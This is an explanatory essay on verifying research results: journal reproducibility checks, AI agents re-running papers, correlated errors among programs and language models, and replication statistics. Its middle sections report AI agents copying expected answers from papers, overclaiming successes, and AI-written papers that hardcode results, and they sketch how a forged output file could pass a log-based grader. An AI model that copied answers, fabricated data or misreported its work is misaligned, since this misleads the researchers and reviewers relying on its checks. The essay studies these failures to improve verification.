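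Suppose a data file accidentally lists every respondent twice. The estimated effect stays the same, but the software calculates the uncertainty as if the sample were twice as large. The t-statistic, which is the effect divided by its standard error, rises by a factor of about √2, for instance from 1.5 to 2.1. Values above 1.96 usually count as significant, so the duplication makes an inconclusive result look significant, and every re-run of the analysis on the same file will reproduce the error.

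Not all the errors in the 110 papers affected the conclusions. But the true error rate is probably above 25%, since most of the checkers couldn't see how the authors had prepared the data.

### Journals that run the code first

Some journals now re-run analyses before publishing them. Miske and colleagues found that the share of the 62 journals in SCORE that do this rose from 3.2% in 2018 to 19.4% by mid-2025. As with rebuilding software, it is better to check at publication than years later, because the authors still have their files and a strong reason to answer emails.

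The *American Journal of Political Science* began checking the quantitative results of every accepted paper in 2014. According to Breznau and colleagues, the checkers couldn't reproduce the results of any of the first 15 papers with the materials the authors had sent. They often had to contact the authors several times before the numbers matched. The results may well have been right, even though the original files weren't enough to confirm them.

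A data editor oversees such checks for the journals of the American Economic Association (AEA). The editor's *Impacts of AEA data editing* counts 4,470 reports on about 2,791 manuscripts. Authors receive each report with notes on how to improve their files before publication, and most papers need no more than two rounds.

Data editors seem to get more authors to share their files. In the 12 journals that Brodeur and colleagues studied, the share of papers with data and code attached rose from 59% in 2014 to about 90% in 2021–2023. At journals that appointed a data editor during that period, much of the improvement came within a year.

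It is harder to tell whether the checks make the results more reproducible. In SCORE, papers from journals that ran checks were precisely reproduced 65.0% of the time, compared with 71.9% for journals that required data and code but didn't run the code, and 40.3% for journals with no such rules. Only two of the 62 journals ran checks even in 2018, so the 65.0% rests on very few papers and doesn't show that checking is useless. The journals may also differ in other ways, such as the kinds of studies they publish.

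### Papers that escape the check

A checker can't re-run an analysis without its data. Miske and colleagues obtained authors' data for 54.1% of the papers in political science and 39.2% in economics, but only 2.9% in education. The papers they tested are therefore a poor sample of the whole literature.

Checkers could obtain the data and confirm the results, at least approximately, for an estimated 17.5% of all the papers. If every paper without data were reproducible, the true share of reproducible papers would be about 93%. The evidence doesn't show where between these figures the true share lies.

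Authors often have innocent reasons for not sharing data. Some may never have received the researchers' emails, and some couldn't get to their office computers during the pandemic. Others had used confidential data. One economics paper used school district records on children exposed to domestic violence, which other researchers can obtain only with the district's written permission.

Still, when sharing is voluntary, authors who suspect that their results would fail a check can avoid it by withholding their data. Journal rules that require sharing make this harder. The researchers obtained data for 87.5% of papers in journals with such rules, compared with 16.0% in journals with no rules on data, code or checks.

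The American Economic Association's *Data and Code Availability Policy* requires authors to supply all their programs even when the raw data are confidential and can't be provided, so that other people can at least read the code for errors. According to the AEA Data Editor's *Licensing Guidance*, authors may in some cases share restricted data with the data editor for a reproducibility check. Readers then have to trust the data editor, but they no longer depend only on the authors' word that the numbers are right.

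## Can AI agents do the re-running?

Re-running a published analysis takes a lot of tedious work. The checker has to install old software, correct file paths that existed only on the author's laptop, and work out which script to run first. AI coding agents are well suited to this, and they can work on many papers at once.

Agents have also improved quickly. In CORE-Bench, a set of tests from 2024, agents re-run the released code of papers with reproducible results. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best agent at first scored 19% on the hardest version, and a later one using Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51.1%. Recent models have effectively saturated the test, according to *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026). PaperBench is harder because agents must replicate 20 machine-learning papers without the authors'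 code. The best agent in the original tests scored 27%, while human experts scored 41% under comparable conditions.

Alizadeh and colleagues built a newer test, SocSci-Repro-Bench, with 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. In a typical task, the agent runs the paper's code and reports one coefficient or reads something off a plot. The researchers ran the code by hand three times and kept only tasks that gave the same answer each time. They also removed clues to each paper's identity and blocked web searches. Ten of the tasks are impossible because data or code is missing, and the agent should say so.

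Over three runs, Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got an average of 93.4% of the tasks right, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1%. Claude Code got every task right for 78.0% of the papers, and Codex for 35.8%. With about four tasks per paper, Codex would have managed only about 15% if its mistakes had been spread evenly. They were concentrated in certain papers, partly because Codex produced no answer for 17.8% of the tasks. This often happened because an R package was missing or a file path was wrong, whereas Claude Code always got the code to run.

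Memorization of the published results during training probably doesn't explain much of the models' success, since Claude Code did slightly better on papers published after its training data ended (96.2%) than on earlier ones (93.3%).

### Copying the expected answer

Claude Code recognised the impossible tasks every time when it had only the code and data. When it also had the paper, its accuracy on those tasks fell to 63.3%, or 11 wrong answers out of 30 (ten tasks, three runs each). The agents tended to take the expected number from the paper and report it as their own result.

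The researchers then nudged the agents towards agreement by adding an instruction to explore "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and choose the results closest to those in the paper.

| What the agent had | Claude Code, all tasks | Claude Code, impossible tasks | Codex, all tasks | Codex, impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 93.4% | 100% | 62.1% | 100% |
| Code, data and paper | 94.5% | 63.3% | 65.4% | 90.0% |
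| Code, data, paper and nudge | 94.1% | 70.0% | 74.1% | 60.0% |

It is fairer to compare the last row with the second than with the first, because the nudge came with the paper. For Claude Code, Alizadeh and colleagues compare it with the first, which makes the nudge look responsible for a fall of 30 percentage points. Compared with the second row, Claude Code did slightly better with the nudge, by two answers out of 30, whereas Codex gave nine more wrong answers. Ten tasks are too few to show much about how the two agents differ. It is safer to conclude that giving an agent the answer can be enough to spoil the check, even if nobody asks it to agree.

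Alizadeh and colleagues worry about a subtler kind of cheating. If the code gives an effect of 0.12 with a p-value of 0.08, and the paper reports 0.18 and 0.03, an agent could keep changing control variables or dropping part of the sample until it gets 0.18. Their experiment doesn't show how often this happens, because the supplied code already gave the right answer on nearly all the tasks, so the agents had no reason to search for another analysis.

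Overall scores rose when the agents had the paper. Some of the improvement was probably genuine, because a paper can explain how the files fit together, and Codex answered more often. But on a task that can be reproduced, a number copied from the paper also counts as correct, so it's unclear from the scores how much of the improvement came from copying.

Impossible tasks made up less than 5% of this test, but incomplete files are much more common in practice. Suppose a journal gives an agent the paper and asks it to check 100 results, 30 of which can't be calculated from the supplied files. With access to the paper, Claude Code got about 96% of the possible tasks right in the test. If it performed at the same rates for the journal, it would return about 78 confirmations, 11 of which would be numbers copied from the paper.

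Claude Code and Codex both scored 100% on the 28 social science papers in CORE-Bench when they could see the papers' titles and authors' names. After Alizadeh and colleagues removed these, Claude Code's score fell to 88.9% of tasks and Codex's to 76.5%. The agents may have used the titles and names to look up or guess some of the original answers.

The obvious remedy is to withhold the published results from the agent. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) tested this on 48 papers. Their system extracts a description of the methods from each paper and passes it, with the data, to an agent that has no access to the paper, its results or the original code. The agent writes its own analysis, and the system compares the results with the published tables cell by cell. It then tries to find the cause of each discrepancy.

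That is independent re-derivation, so it will produce some innocent mismatches, as it did for the human teams who worked without the code. A checker who only wants a re-run can give the agent the code but not the paper, and have a separate program compare the results. Someone also has to delete any saved results from the authors' files. In tests by Salunkhe and colleagues, nine of 400 runs failed mainly because the agent reported a number included in the authors' release.

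### When the authors released less

Those tests used RECLAIM, a set of 100 papers from the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Unlike most earlier tests, it includes papers whose authors released no code. Salunkhe and colleagues chose one result from each paper, usually from the experiment that needs the fewest resources while still supporting the main claim. For a paper on adapting image models, for example, the agent has to run the experiment itself and reach 79.42% accuracy on a set of test images, within a stated tolerance.

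They tried four models once on each paper: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B, MiniMax-M2.7 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. These were the best results:

| What the authors released | What the agent had to do | Best model | Papers reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | Run the released model | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| Code and data | Train the model first | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9 of 33 (27%) |
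| No code, though the data were public | Write the code as well | Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 of 33 (15%) |

Salunkhe and colleagues cite a human effort that reproduced 162 of 255 machine-learning papers (64%) without using the authors' code. The papers and rules differed, so the comparison with 15% is only rough.

Each paper came with a budget of GPU time, and failed attempts used only 29% of it on average, so lack of computing time wasn't the main problem. On the 12 most demanding papers, the agents used 6.2% of the available time and succeeded once in 48 attempts. Salunkhe and colleagues point to similar behaviour in MirrorCode, a test in which agents rebuild whole programs. In 97.4% of those runs, the agent submitted its work before using half of its token budget.

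The most common mistake, made in 63 of the 400 runs, was implementing the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Successful agents usually ran the authors' main program. When they had to rebuild part of a method, they tested that part against a published result before using much GPU time on it.

A failed attempt is therefore weak evidence against a paper. If one paper in ten reports a result that nobody could obtain, and the agent also fails on 59% of the sound papers, a failure raises the probability of a bad result from 10% to only 16%. For papers without code, where even the best agent failed 85% of the time, the probability rises to only 12%. In 76 runs, the agent followed the method faithfully and still missed the target. Salunkhe and colleagues had no human reproductions to compare these with, so they can't tell how many of the misses came from the agent's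 mistakes, differences in seeds and hardware, or errors in the papers. For seven papers, the released files specified a different setting from the one in the text.

These rates probably understate what the best agents can do, because the researchers left out Claude, GPT and Gemini to save money. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Hughes, 2026) does include stronger models. Hughes trained an agent called Faraday specifically to replicate papers, and it did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on tasks it hadn't trained on. Faraday has only 27 billion parameters, the same as the Qwen model in RECLAIM, although it can use other coding agents as tools. Training on replication may therefore matter as much as model size.

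### A grader that reads the logs

Someone also has to check whether the agent reproduced the result. In RECLAIM, the agents' own verdicts were a poor guide. They claimed 128 successes, but the grader credited them with 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 and was credited with 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash underclaimed, reporting 19 when the grader credited it with 27.

The grader was another AI model, Claude Sonnet 5. It treated the agent's report as unverified, traced each number in it to the command that produced it, and checked that the agent had run the right experiment. If the evidence was unclear, it recalculated the score from the agent's saved outputs. It gave zero for any number copied from the paper. The grader never repeated the experiment, so the check still depended on records.

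If the leaf-sorting agent had saved its model's 2,000 predictions, a grader of this kind could count 1,826 correct ones and confirm the 91.3%. But an agent could produce a file with the same score without training anything, by copying the correct labels and changing 174 of them. The transcript would probably reveal this if the software around the agent recorded every command and the agent couldn't edit the recording.

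Three people also graded the runs, and the AI grader's results matched theirs fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.82 (F1 combines false alarms and misses, and 1 is perfect). The people and the AI used the same rubric, so a well-forged file could have passed both checks. Repeating a random sample of the 73 successes would have been a fairly cheap safeguard, since the average run cost $12.21.

### 2,226 conference papers in 19 days

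In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, held a public competition to reproduce papers from ICML, another large machine-learning conference (Hugging Face, 2026). Participants had their coding agents try to reproduce papers and published the results in online logbooks. An automated judge gave a verdict on each claim. According to Abid's summary in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers in 19 days.

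The judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, but only 12% (266 papers) were fully reproduced. At least one claim was falsified or contested in 23% of the papers. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

"Verified" is used loosely here. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the guide for participating agents, told them to run full-scale experiments where feasible and to label smaller ones as toy versions. But if a paper used an expensive commercial model that wasn't part of its contribution, the agent could substitute a similar open one and still get credit for a full reproduction. That is a useful test of whether the claim holds with another model, but it can't show that the paper's own numbers are right.

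The judge also worked from the logbooks. Hugging Face's software saves the commands and their output, but participants publish the logbooks from their own accounts and can edit the files. The full record of an agent's session was optional except for two special prizes. A verdict therefore depends partly on what each participant chose to show.

Hugging Face awarded two points for either a full reproduction or a full falsification, one for a toy version and none for an inconclusive result. This gave agents a reason to sound certain, though not to favour the paper. The scoring also rewarded volume. Replying to a forum post by the runner-up, ProCreations, another user counted 352 logbooks for ProCreations and 363 for the winner, or about 19 a day each.

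Some of this work had little to do with the papers. One logbook, *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, reports a test of a model on ten problems, with several attempts at each. It calls this a fair substitute for reproducing a paper because most of the conference's papers on language models claim improvements in accuracy, reasoning or efficiency. By that argument, the same ten problems could count as a test of hundreds of papers. The logbook does label the result a toy version and gives its expected score as only two points.

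The user who replied to ProCreations found 405 claims that the judge had marked verified in one logbook and falsified in another. One was a mathematical claim about values of a quantity α up to and including 2/3. ProCreations's agent tested α = 2/3 and found the claim failed there. Another participant's agent tested 0.1, 0.25, 0.4 and 0.5, where the claim held. It also got a bad result at 0.66 but attributed it to slow convergence. The judge accepted both logbooks because each supported its own conclusion.

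The same user said the verdict "describes the logbook, not the paper." A majority vote wouldn't help, because ten more agents, especially if they were built on the same model, could all test easy values in the middle of the range and wrongly confirm the claim. Somebody has to read the claim and notice that the endpoint matters.

People reviewed the claimed falsifications and found that some were wrong and others were real. Among the real ones, Abid lists a flawed theorem about robustness, a formula in one paper that didn't match its code, and an evaluation distorted by padding, the filler that makes texts the same length. Several authors confirmed the findings and began corrections. The competition seems to have worked well for finding papers that deserve a closer look, but its verdicts are much less useful as a final judgement on any one paper.

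### Papers that AI systems wrote

AI agents also write papers, and other agents can check them. *FABSCORE* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues) examined 144 AI-written papers that came with code. Ninety were from three automated research systems, and the other 54 were submitted to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with AI as the main author.

Their system, FabScore, uses Claude Code to list every numerical result in a paper and compare it with the code and any stored logs. It runs the code only if reading isn't enough to check a result. It found 6,978 claims, verified 50.0% of them, classified 21.2% as fabricated and couldn't settle the rest. Chen and colleagues use "fabricated" for any mismatch between the paper and what the code does or produces, including honest bugs, so the word is strong for some of these cases.

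Fabrication rates varied widely between systems. FabScore classified more than half of the claims from MLR-Agent, a 2025 system, as fabricated, but only 0.4% of those from FARS, the newest system. Of the accepted conference papers, 59.3% contained at least one fabrication.

FabScore sorts the fabrications into three groups:

| What was false | Number of claims | Most common case |
|---|---|---|
| The data | 99 | Invented data replaced the real data described in the paper |
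| The experiment | 1,174 | Fixed or simulated values replaced part of the experiment |
| The reported result | 206 | The number conflicted with the stored logs |

Comparing papers with their own stored logs or other saved files exposed 85.9% of the 206 false results. In one paper from FARS, the text reports an improvement of about 10 percentage points, but the results file shows 2.2. Re-execution exposed another 21 false results (10.2%), and 2.9% were mathematically impossible. Re-execution would probably have exposed more if FabScore had run all the code, since many numbers that conflict with a log would also conflict with a fresh run.

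Re-execution may not help, though, with the largest group, the 44.6% of false experiments (about 524 claims) in which the code replaced some part of the experiment with fixed or simulated values. For example, one conference paper reports a success rate of 85.5%, defined as the share of attempts in which the system completes its task. The code never measures this and instead adds random variation to a fixed value of 0.85. A checker who reran it with the same seed would get exactly the same numbers.

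A checker can sometimes expose such code without reading it closely, by changing an input that should affect the result. If someone shuffles the labels on the leaf photographs before the script trains and tests its model, a real score should fall to roughly chance level, but a script with a fixed score will still print 91.3%.

Checking the stored logs caught only agents careless enough to leave the correct number in their files. If an agent forges the log as well, the checker has to re-run the experiment.

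Chen and colleagues also looked at the AI reviews that the conference papers had received. The reviewers had raised concerns about only 142 (14%) of the 1,027 fabricated claims that FabScore found in 38 of these papers. They mostly noticed contradictions within the text. Of the 49 reviews that caught any fabricated claims, about 4% pointed to a mismatch between the paper and its code.

The fabrications FabScore reports are rarely false positives. In a sample of 30 papers, human experts confirmed 142 of the 144 it reported. Nobody measured how many it missed, but there may have been many. When the researchers used Codex instead of Claude Code on the same sample, the experts confirmed 270 fabrications and rejected another 67. The two agents may have divided the results into claims differently, so the counts aren't strictly comparable, but the true fabrication rate could well be above 21.2%.

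Papers by human researchers have similar problems. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used an AI system called AuditOwl to compare 100 randomly chosen papers with their code. It retrieved code for 87 of them and reported 609 discrepancies, mostly missing code, which makes re-running impossible, and differences between the method described and the one implemented. It found the code behind every result it tried to trace for only 8% of the papers.

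Li, Wei and colleagues likewise found that agents could identify many real obstacles to reproduction without running any code. They compared the agents' findings on 1,149 machine-learning papers with problems that people had already reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Reading the code first can therefore save a checker a long and pointless attempt to run it.

People still have to decide whether to trust the agent's findings. Eleven researchers assessed 120 of AuditOwl's findings and judged 1.7% incorrect and another 8.3% trivial. Each finding cites specific places in the paper and the code, and about half come with a small test the agent wrote and ran. A sceptical author or reviewer can rerun that test, which is much quicker than repeating the whole study.

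## When does an independent derivation add more than another run?

Rerunning code repeats its bugs, whether a person or an agent reruns it, but new code written from the description may expose them. How much the new code adds depends on how often separately written versions contain the same errors.

### Double programming and the FDA

Drug companies commonly check the analysis of a clinical trial by double programming. One programmer writes the code that turns patients' records into results. A second writes another program from the same specification, without seeing the first one's code, and software compares the outputs. Scian, a company that runs trials for others, checks its datasets this way with a comparison tool in SAS, the usual statistics software in the industry. The second programmer has to match the content of the results, such as a p-value, but not the layout of the tables.

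Suppose the specification excludes patients who never took a dose, and the first programmer forgets this. The first program counts 412 patients and the second 405, so the comparison exposes the error. But double programming doesn't check the specification or the data. If the specification wrongly excludes everyone who dropped out because of side effects, both programs will leave those patients out and their results will match.

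Independent dual programming is very popular, but Zheng found no earlier research on its reliability (*Probability of Undetectable Error in Independent Dual Programming Validation*).

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can also question the specification. TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for open trial results, says the FDA routinely demands raw trial data and analyses them itself. According to an archived page from an FDA handbook, *Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*, a reviewer who disagrees with the company about which patients to count may retest the drug's effectiveness on a different selection of patients.

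RAPS (2022), a society for regulatory specialists, reported on the European Medicines Agency's (EMA's) plans for a pilot. At the time, EMA didn't routinely require raw data. In the pilot, reviewers settled some questions by analysing the data instead of asking the company, but EMA also found that it needed more expertise in statistical programming.

A reanalysis takes the submitted data as given, so it can't show whether a hospital assigned patients to treatments at random or recorded their side effects honestly. The FDA therefore also sends auditors to some trial sites, where they check the randomisation, the blinding and individual patients' records, according to the National Academies.

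### The cost of shared mistakes

Suppose that each of two routes gives a wrong result with probability p, and that their failures have correlation r. Then

probability that both are wrong = p² + r·p(1 − p)

The first term is the probability of two independent failures, and the second adds the effect of shared causes. When r is 1, the total is p, because the second route fails whenever the first does. With p = 0.1, both routes are wrong 1% of the time if r = 0 and 5.5% of the time if r = 0.5.

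Two wrong results don't necessarily pass a comparison, however. If the right count is 405 patients and the programs give 412 and 398, the mismatch still alerts the checker. Only the same wrong answer gets through. The first two rows of this table assume that two wrong routes give the same wrong answer 60% of the time:

| Second route | r | Both wrong | Both wrong with the same answer | Share of matching results that are wrong |
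|---|---|---|---|---|
| New code, independent mistakes | 0 | 1% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| New code, some shared mistakes | 0.5 | 5.5% | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| The same code again | 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If the question has only two possible answers, two wrong routes always agree, so the comparison misses every shared failure.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software very reliable by having several teams write the same program, running all the versions together and taking the majority answer. They called this N-version programming, and they assumed in their calculations that the versions would fail independently.

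Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave students at two American universities a specification for a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students wrote 27 programs without discussing them with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. A program failed a test if any of its 241 true-or-false outputs differed from those of a well-tested reference program.

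Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed together.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not when the computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot one of the two cases in which three points lie on a straight line. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them.

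Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to propose N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment, arguing that its student programmers had worked too casually and tested too little. In their own experiment at UCLA, they had found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed from six programs before acceptance.

Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They added that the UCLA group had counted identical faults but apparently never tested whether failures coincided. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The 64-page UCLA specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programs little room to differ.

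NASA researchers led a further study of 20 programs from four universities, which, according to Knight and Leveson, also found that failures were not independent. John Kelly, one of the critics, co-authored the published version, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991). That makes it hard to blame the 1986 result on careless students, though all these programs were small. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that no experiment could justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail.

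Another critic, Mark Joseph, objected that a vote gives a wrong result only when the programs make similar errors. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no majority answer has failed anyway. This is true of a missile system, but someone checking work wants to know when two programs disagree. Still, the shared failures probably did involve matching errors, because votes on each of the 241 outputs gave the same results as votes on whole sets of outputs, and a true-or-false output can be wrong in only one way.

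Extra versions still helped a lot. A majority vote among three programs failed on about 40 inputs in a million, compared with 700 for a single program. But if the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed on only about one in a million.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs they asked for, 48 passed the first 200 tests. Two or more of these 48 failed on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

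Many of the agents made the same geometrical mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, their programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Even when two programs were written in different languages, they often failed on exactly the same inputs. This happened in 81 of the 146 such pairs in which both programs had failures.

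Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of this gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. The other programs averaged about 173 failures each.

### Do different language models make different mistakes?

Using a second AI model as the checker is inexpensive, but the two models may make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 2025). When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

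The rate can be higher in a specialised field. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Models are more likely to choose some wrong options than others, so comparing their agreement with random choice can overstate how correlated their errors are. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, accounted for this by estimating how likely other models were to choose each option. Across 38 models, pairs still gave the same wrong answer more often than expected. For the pairs whose writing patterns differed most, the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs. Differences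 in the meaning of what they wrote predicted the excess much less well.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. With an error rate of 8%, the formula gives a 4.8% chance that two such judges are both wrong, which means they agree on the wrong answer because there are only two options. About 5.1% of the verdicts they agree on would be wrong, compared with 8% for a single judge and 0.8% for two judges whose errors were independent.

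A weaker model with more independent errors isn't necessarily a better checker. In the same study, errors by leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07, but the small models were wrong about 34% of the time, compared with about 11% for the six leading models tested. If a leading model and a small model agreed, their shared verdict would be wrong about 7.4% of the time, compared with 6.2% for two leading models. The small model would also disagree with the leading model about a third of the time, usually because the small model was wrong.

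Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges n correlated ones are worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Their main group of ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21, so it was worth only about 3.5 independent judges.

The correlation varies with the task. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five models on 500 everyday calculations and found that the correlation between two models' results, scored as right or wrong, ranged from about 0.38 to 0.65. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters. A checker should therefore estimate r on similar problems with known answers instead of borrowing a figure from another field.

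Asking the same model again is usually a weaker check than asking a different one. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models gained little from checking their own solutions and often gained more from checking those of another model family. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested voting among programs written for 224 problems. Groups of five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but only 24% when one model had written all five. Changing the programming language helped a little, and changing the style of the prompt hardly mattered.

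Shared errors also distort grades. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. The bias was often worse when the two models came from the same company. An AI grader that confirms a paper's result may have missed the same flaw as the agent that wrote the paper.

### Keeping the second route separate

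A checker can separate the two routes in several ways, which expose different mistakes:

| What is separate | What it can expose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The person or model | Slips and personal habits | A second programmer in a clinical trial |
| The tools | Bugs in the software both routes would use | A different compiler in diverse double-compiling |
| The source of the data | Errors or inventions in the worker's data | A bank's own record of a payment |
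| The specification | A bad definition or exclusion rule | An FDA reviewer's own selection of patients |

Changing only the software may not achieve much. *Comparing JMP and SAS® for Validating Clinical Trials* (Schlotzhauer, 2010) describes checking trial results in a second statistics program, which could expose a bug in the first. But if the same person writes both analyses, they will probably misread an ambiguous instruction the same way both times.

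An independent specification is harder to arrange. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier experiment in which programmers worked from specifications in three different languages. One person had written all three, so a single misunderstanding could have affected every program. In another project, researchers compared two independent specifications before any programming began, which gave them a chance to correct faults that every program would have shared.

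The programmers also need a way to ask questions without sharing ideas with each other. If they settle an unclear rule together, their programs will agree on it even if they chose the wrong meaning. Knight and Leveson answered questions by email and wrote to all the students when a question revealed a general flaw in the specification.

Finally, the second programmer shouldn't see the expected answer. AI agents sometimes copy it, as the tests with impossible tasks showed, and even an honest person may stop looking for bugs once the numbers match. Whoever compares the results should therefore report only which ones differ. Both programmers should then go back to the specification, because if the second edits the new code until the results match, the new code will probably reproduce the first program's bug.

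## What does repeating an experiment with new data show?

Two people who write separate programs can still get the same wrong answer if both programs read the same bad data. In a replication, the checker gathers new data, so invented or lucky numbers in the original data no longer help the worker pass the check.

Suppose a worker reports that text-message reminders raise a clinic's attendance from 80% to 88% of appointments. If a checker sends reminders to a random half of a new group of patients, any invented records in the original study cannot affect who turns up.

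### How much to believe a success or a failure

The power of a replication is the probability that it finds a significant effect if the claimed effect is real. With 440 patients in each group, the power to detect a rise from 80% to 88% is about 90%. If reminders do nothing, a test at the usual 0.05 threshold will still give a significant result 5% of the time. Half of those results will be in the wrong direction, so the chance of a false success is 2.5%.

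If the claim was as likely to be true as false beforehand, the odds on it become:

after a success: 0.90 ÷ 0.025 = 36 to 1, a probability of 97%

after a failure: 0.10 ÷ 0.975 = 0.103 to 1, a probability of 9%

A smaller replication has less power, which mostly affects what the checker can learn from a failure:

| Patients per group | Power | Probability of the claim after a success | After a failure |
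|---|---|---|---|
| 440 | 90% | 97% | 9% |
| 160 | 50% | 95% | 34% |
| 85 | 30% | 92% | 42% |

A successful replication is good evidence even if the study is small, because false successes are rare at any sample size. But with 85 patients per group, the replication would miss a real effect 70% of the time, so a failure would be only weak evidence against the claim.

The starting odds matter too. If a surprising claim has a one in ten chance of being true, a successful replication with 90% power raises that chance to only 80%. A second, independent success would raise it to 99%.

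This calculation assumes that reminders either raise attendance by eight percentage points or have no effect. If they raise it by three points, the replication with 440 patients per group will detect the effect only about a fifth of the time. A failed replication is therefore evidence against an eight-point effect, but much weaker evidence that reminders have no effect at all.

A successful replication doesn't prove the worker's explanation, either. If both studies compared patients who had signed up for reminders with patients who hadn't, those who signed up could have attended more often because they were better organised, not because of the reminders.

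### About half of 164 papers

SCORE, the programme that re-ran published analyses, also repeated studies with new data. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. All the claims were positive results, meaning the original researchers had found an effect.

Before each replication, an independent editor had the plan reviewed by other researchers, including an original author if one was willing. The replication team then registered the plan publicly. The teams collected new data for 98 papers, and for the other 66 they found existing data that the original study hadn't used.

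Counting each paper once, 49.3% replicated, meaning the new result was significant and in the original direction. Another 40.4% gave no significant result, and 9.7% gave a significant result in the opposite direction. Counting each claim separately, 55.1% replicated.

The replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect an effect as large as the original one. By the earlier formula, a failure at that power should reduce a 50% probability of such an effect to less than 1%. The replications had less power to detect smaller effects, and the effects turned out to be much smaller. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

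The median replication had 545 observations. A study of that size will almost certainly detect a correlation of 0.25, but it has only about a 65% chance of detecting one of 0.10. If the probability that a correlation of 0.10 exists was 50% before the replication, a failure reduces it to 26%. Many of the failures are therefore strong evidence against the published effect but only moderate evidence against a weaker one.

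Effect sizes are likely to shrink somewhat in replications even when everyone is honest. The original studies had a median of 206 observations, and in a study of that size only correlations of about 0.14 or more are significant. If the true correlation is 0.10, such a study can get a significant result only by overestimating it, and the significant estimates will average about 0.18. Choosing only positive results for replication favours these overestimates. However, Tyner and colleagues found that almost 90% of the results reported in a subsample of papers were significant, so much of the selection probably happened before publication.

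The blog post *Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?* objects that nobody can call the rate low without first setting a target. That is reasonable when judging how well a field is doing, since a field that tests risky ideas should expect many of them to fail. But for judging whether the published effects are accurate, a natural benchmark is the replication rate expected if every effect were real and as large as reported. That rate is about 93%, because average power was 97.3% for replications with new data and 86.8% for those with existing data.

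The rate may not apply to the whole literature. The programme randomly chose 1,500 papers that teams could repeat, but teams started work on only 198, depending on who had the skills, time and money. Studies that are cheap to repeat may be more or less reliable than expensive ones. The differences between fields, from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, could easily be due to chance, since education contributed only 13 papers.

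### Why 13 measures disagree

Tyner and colleagues also judged the same replications by 12 other measures. The success rates ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%, with a median of 49.3%.

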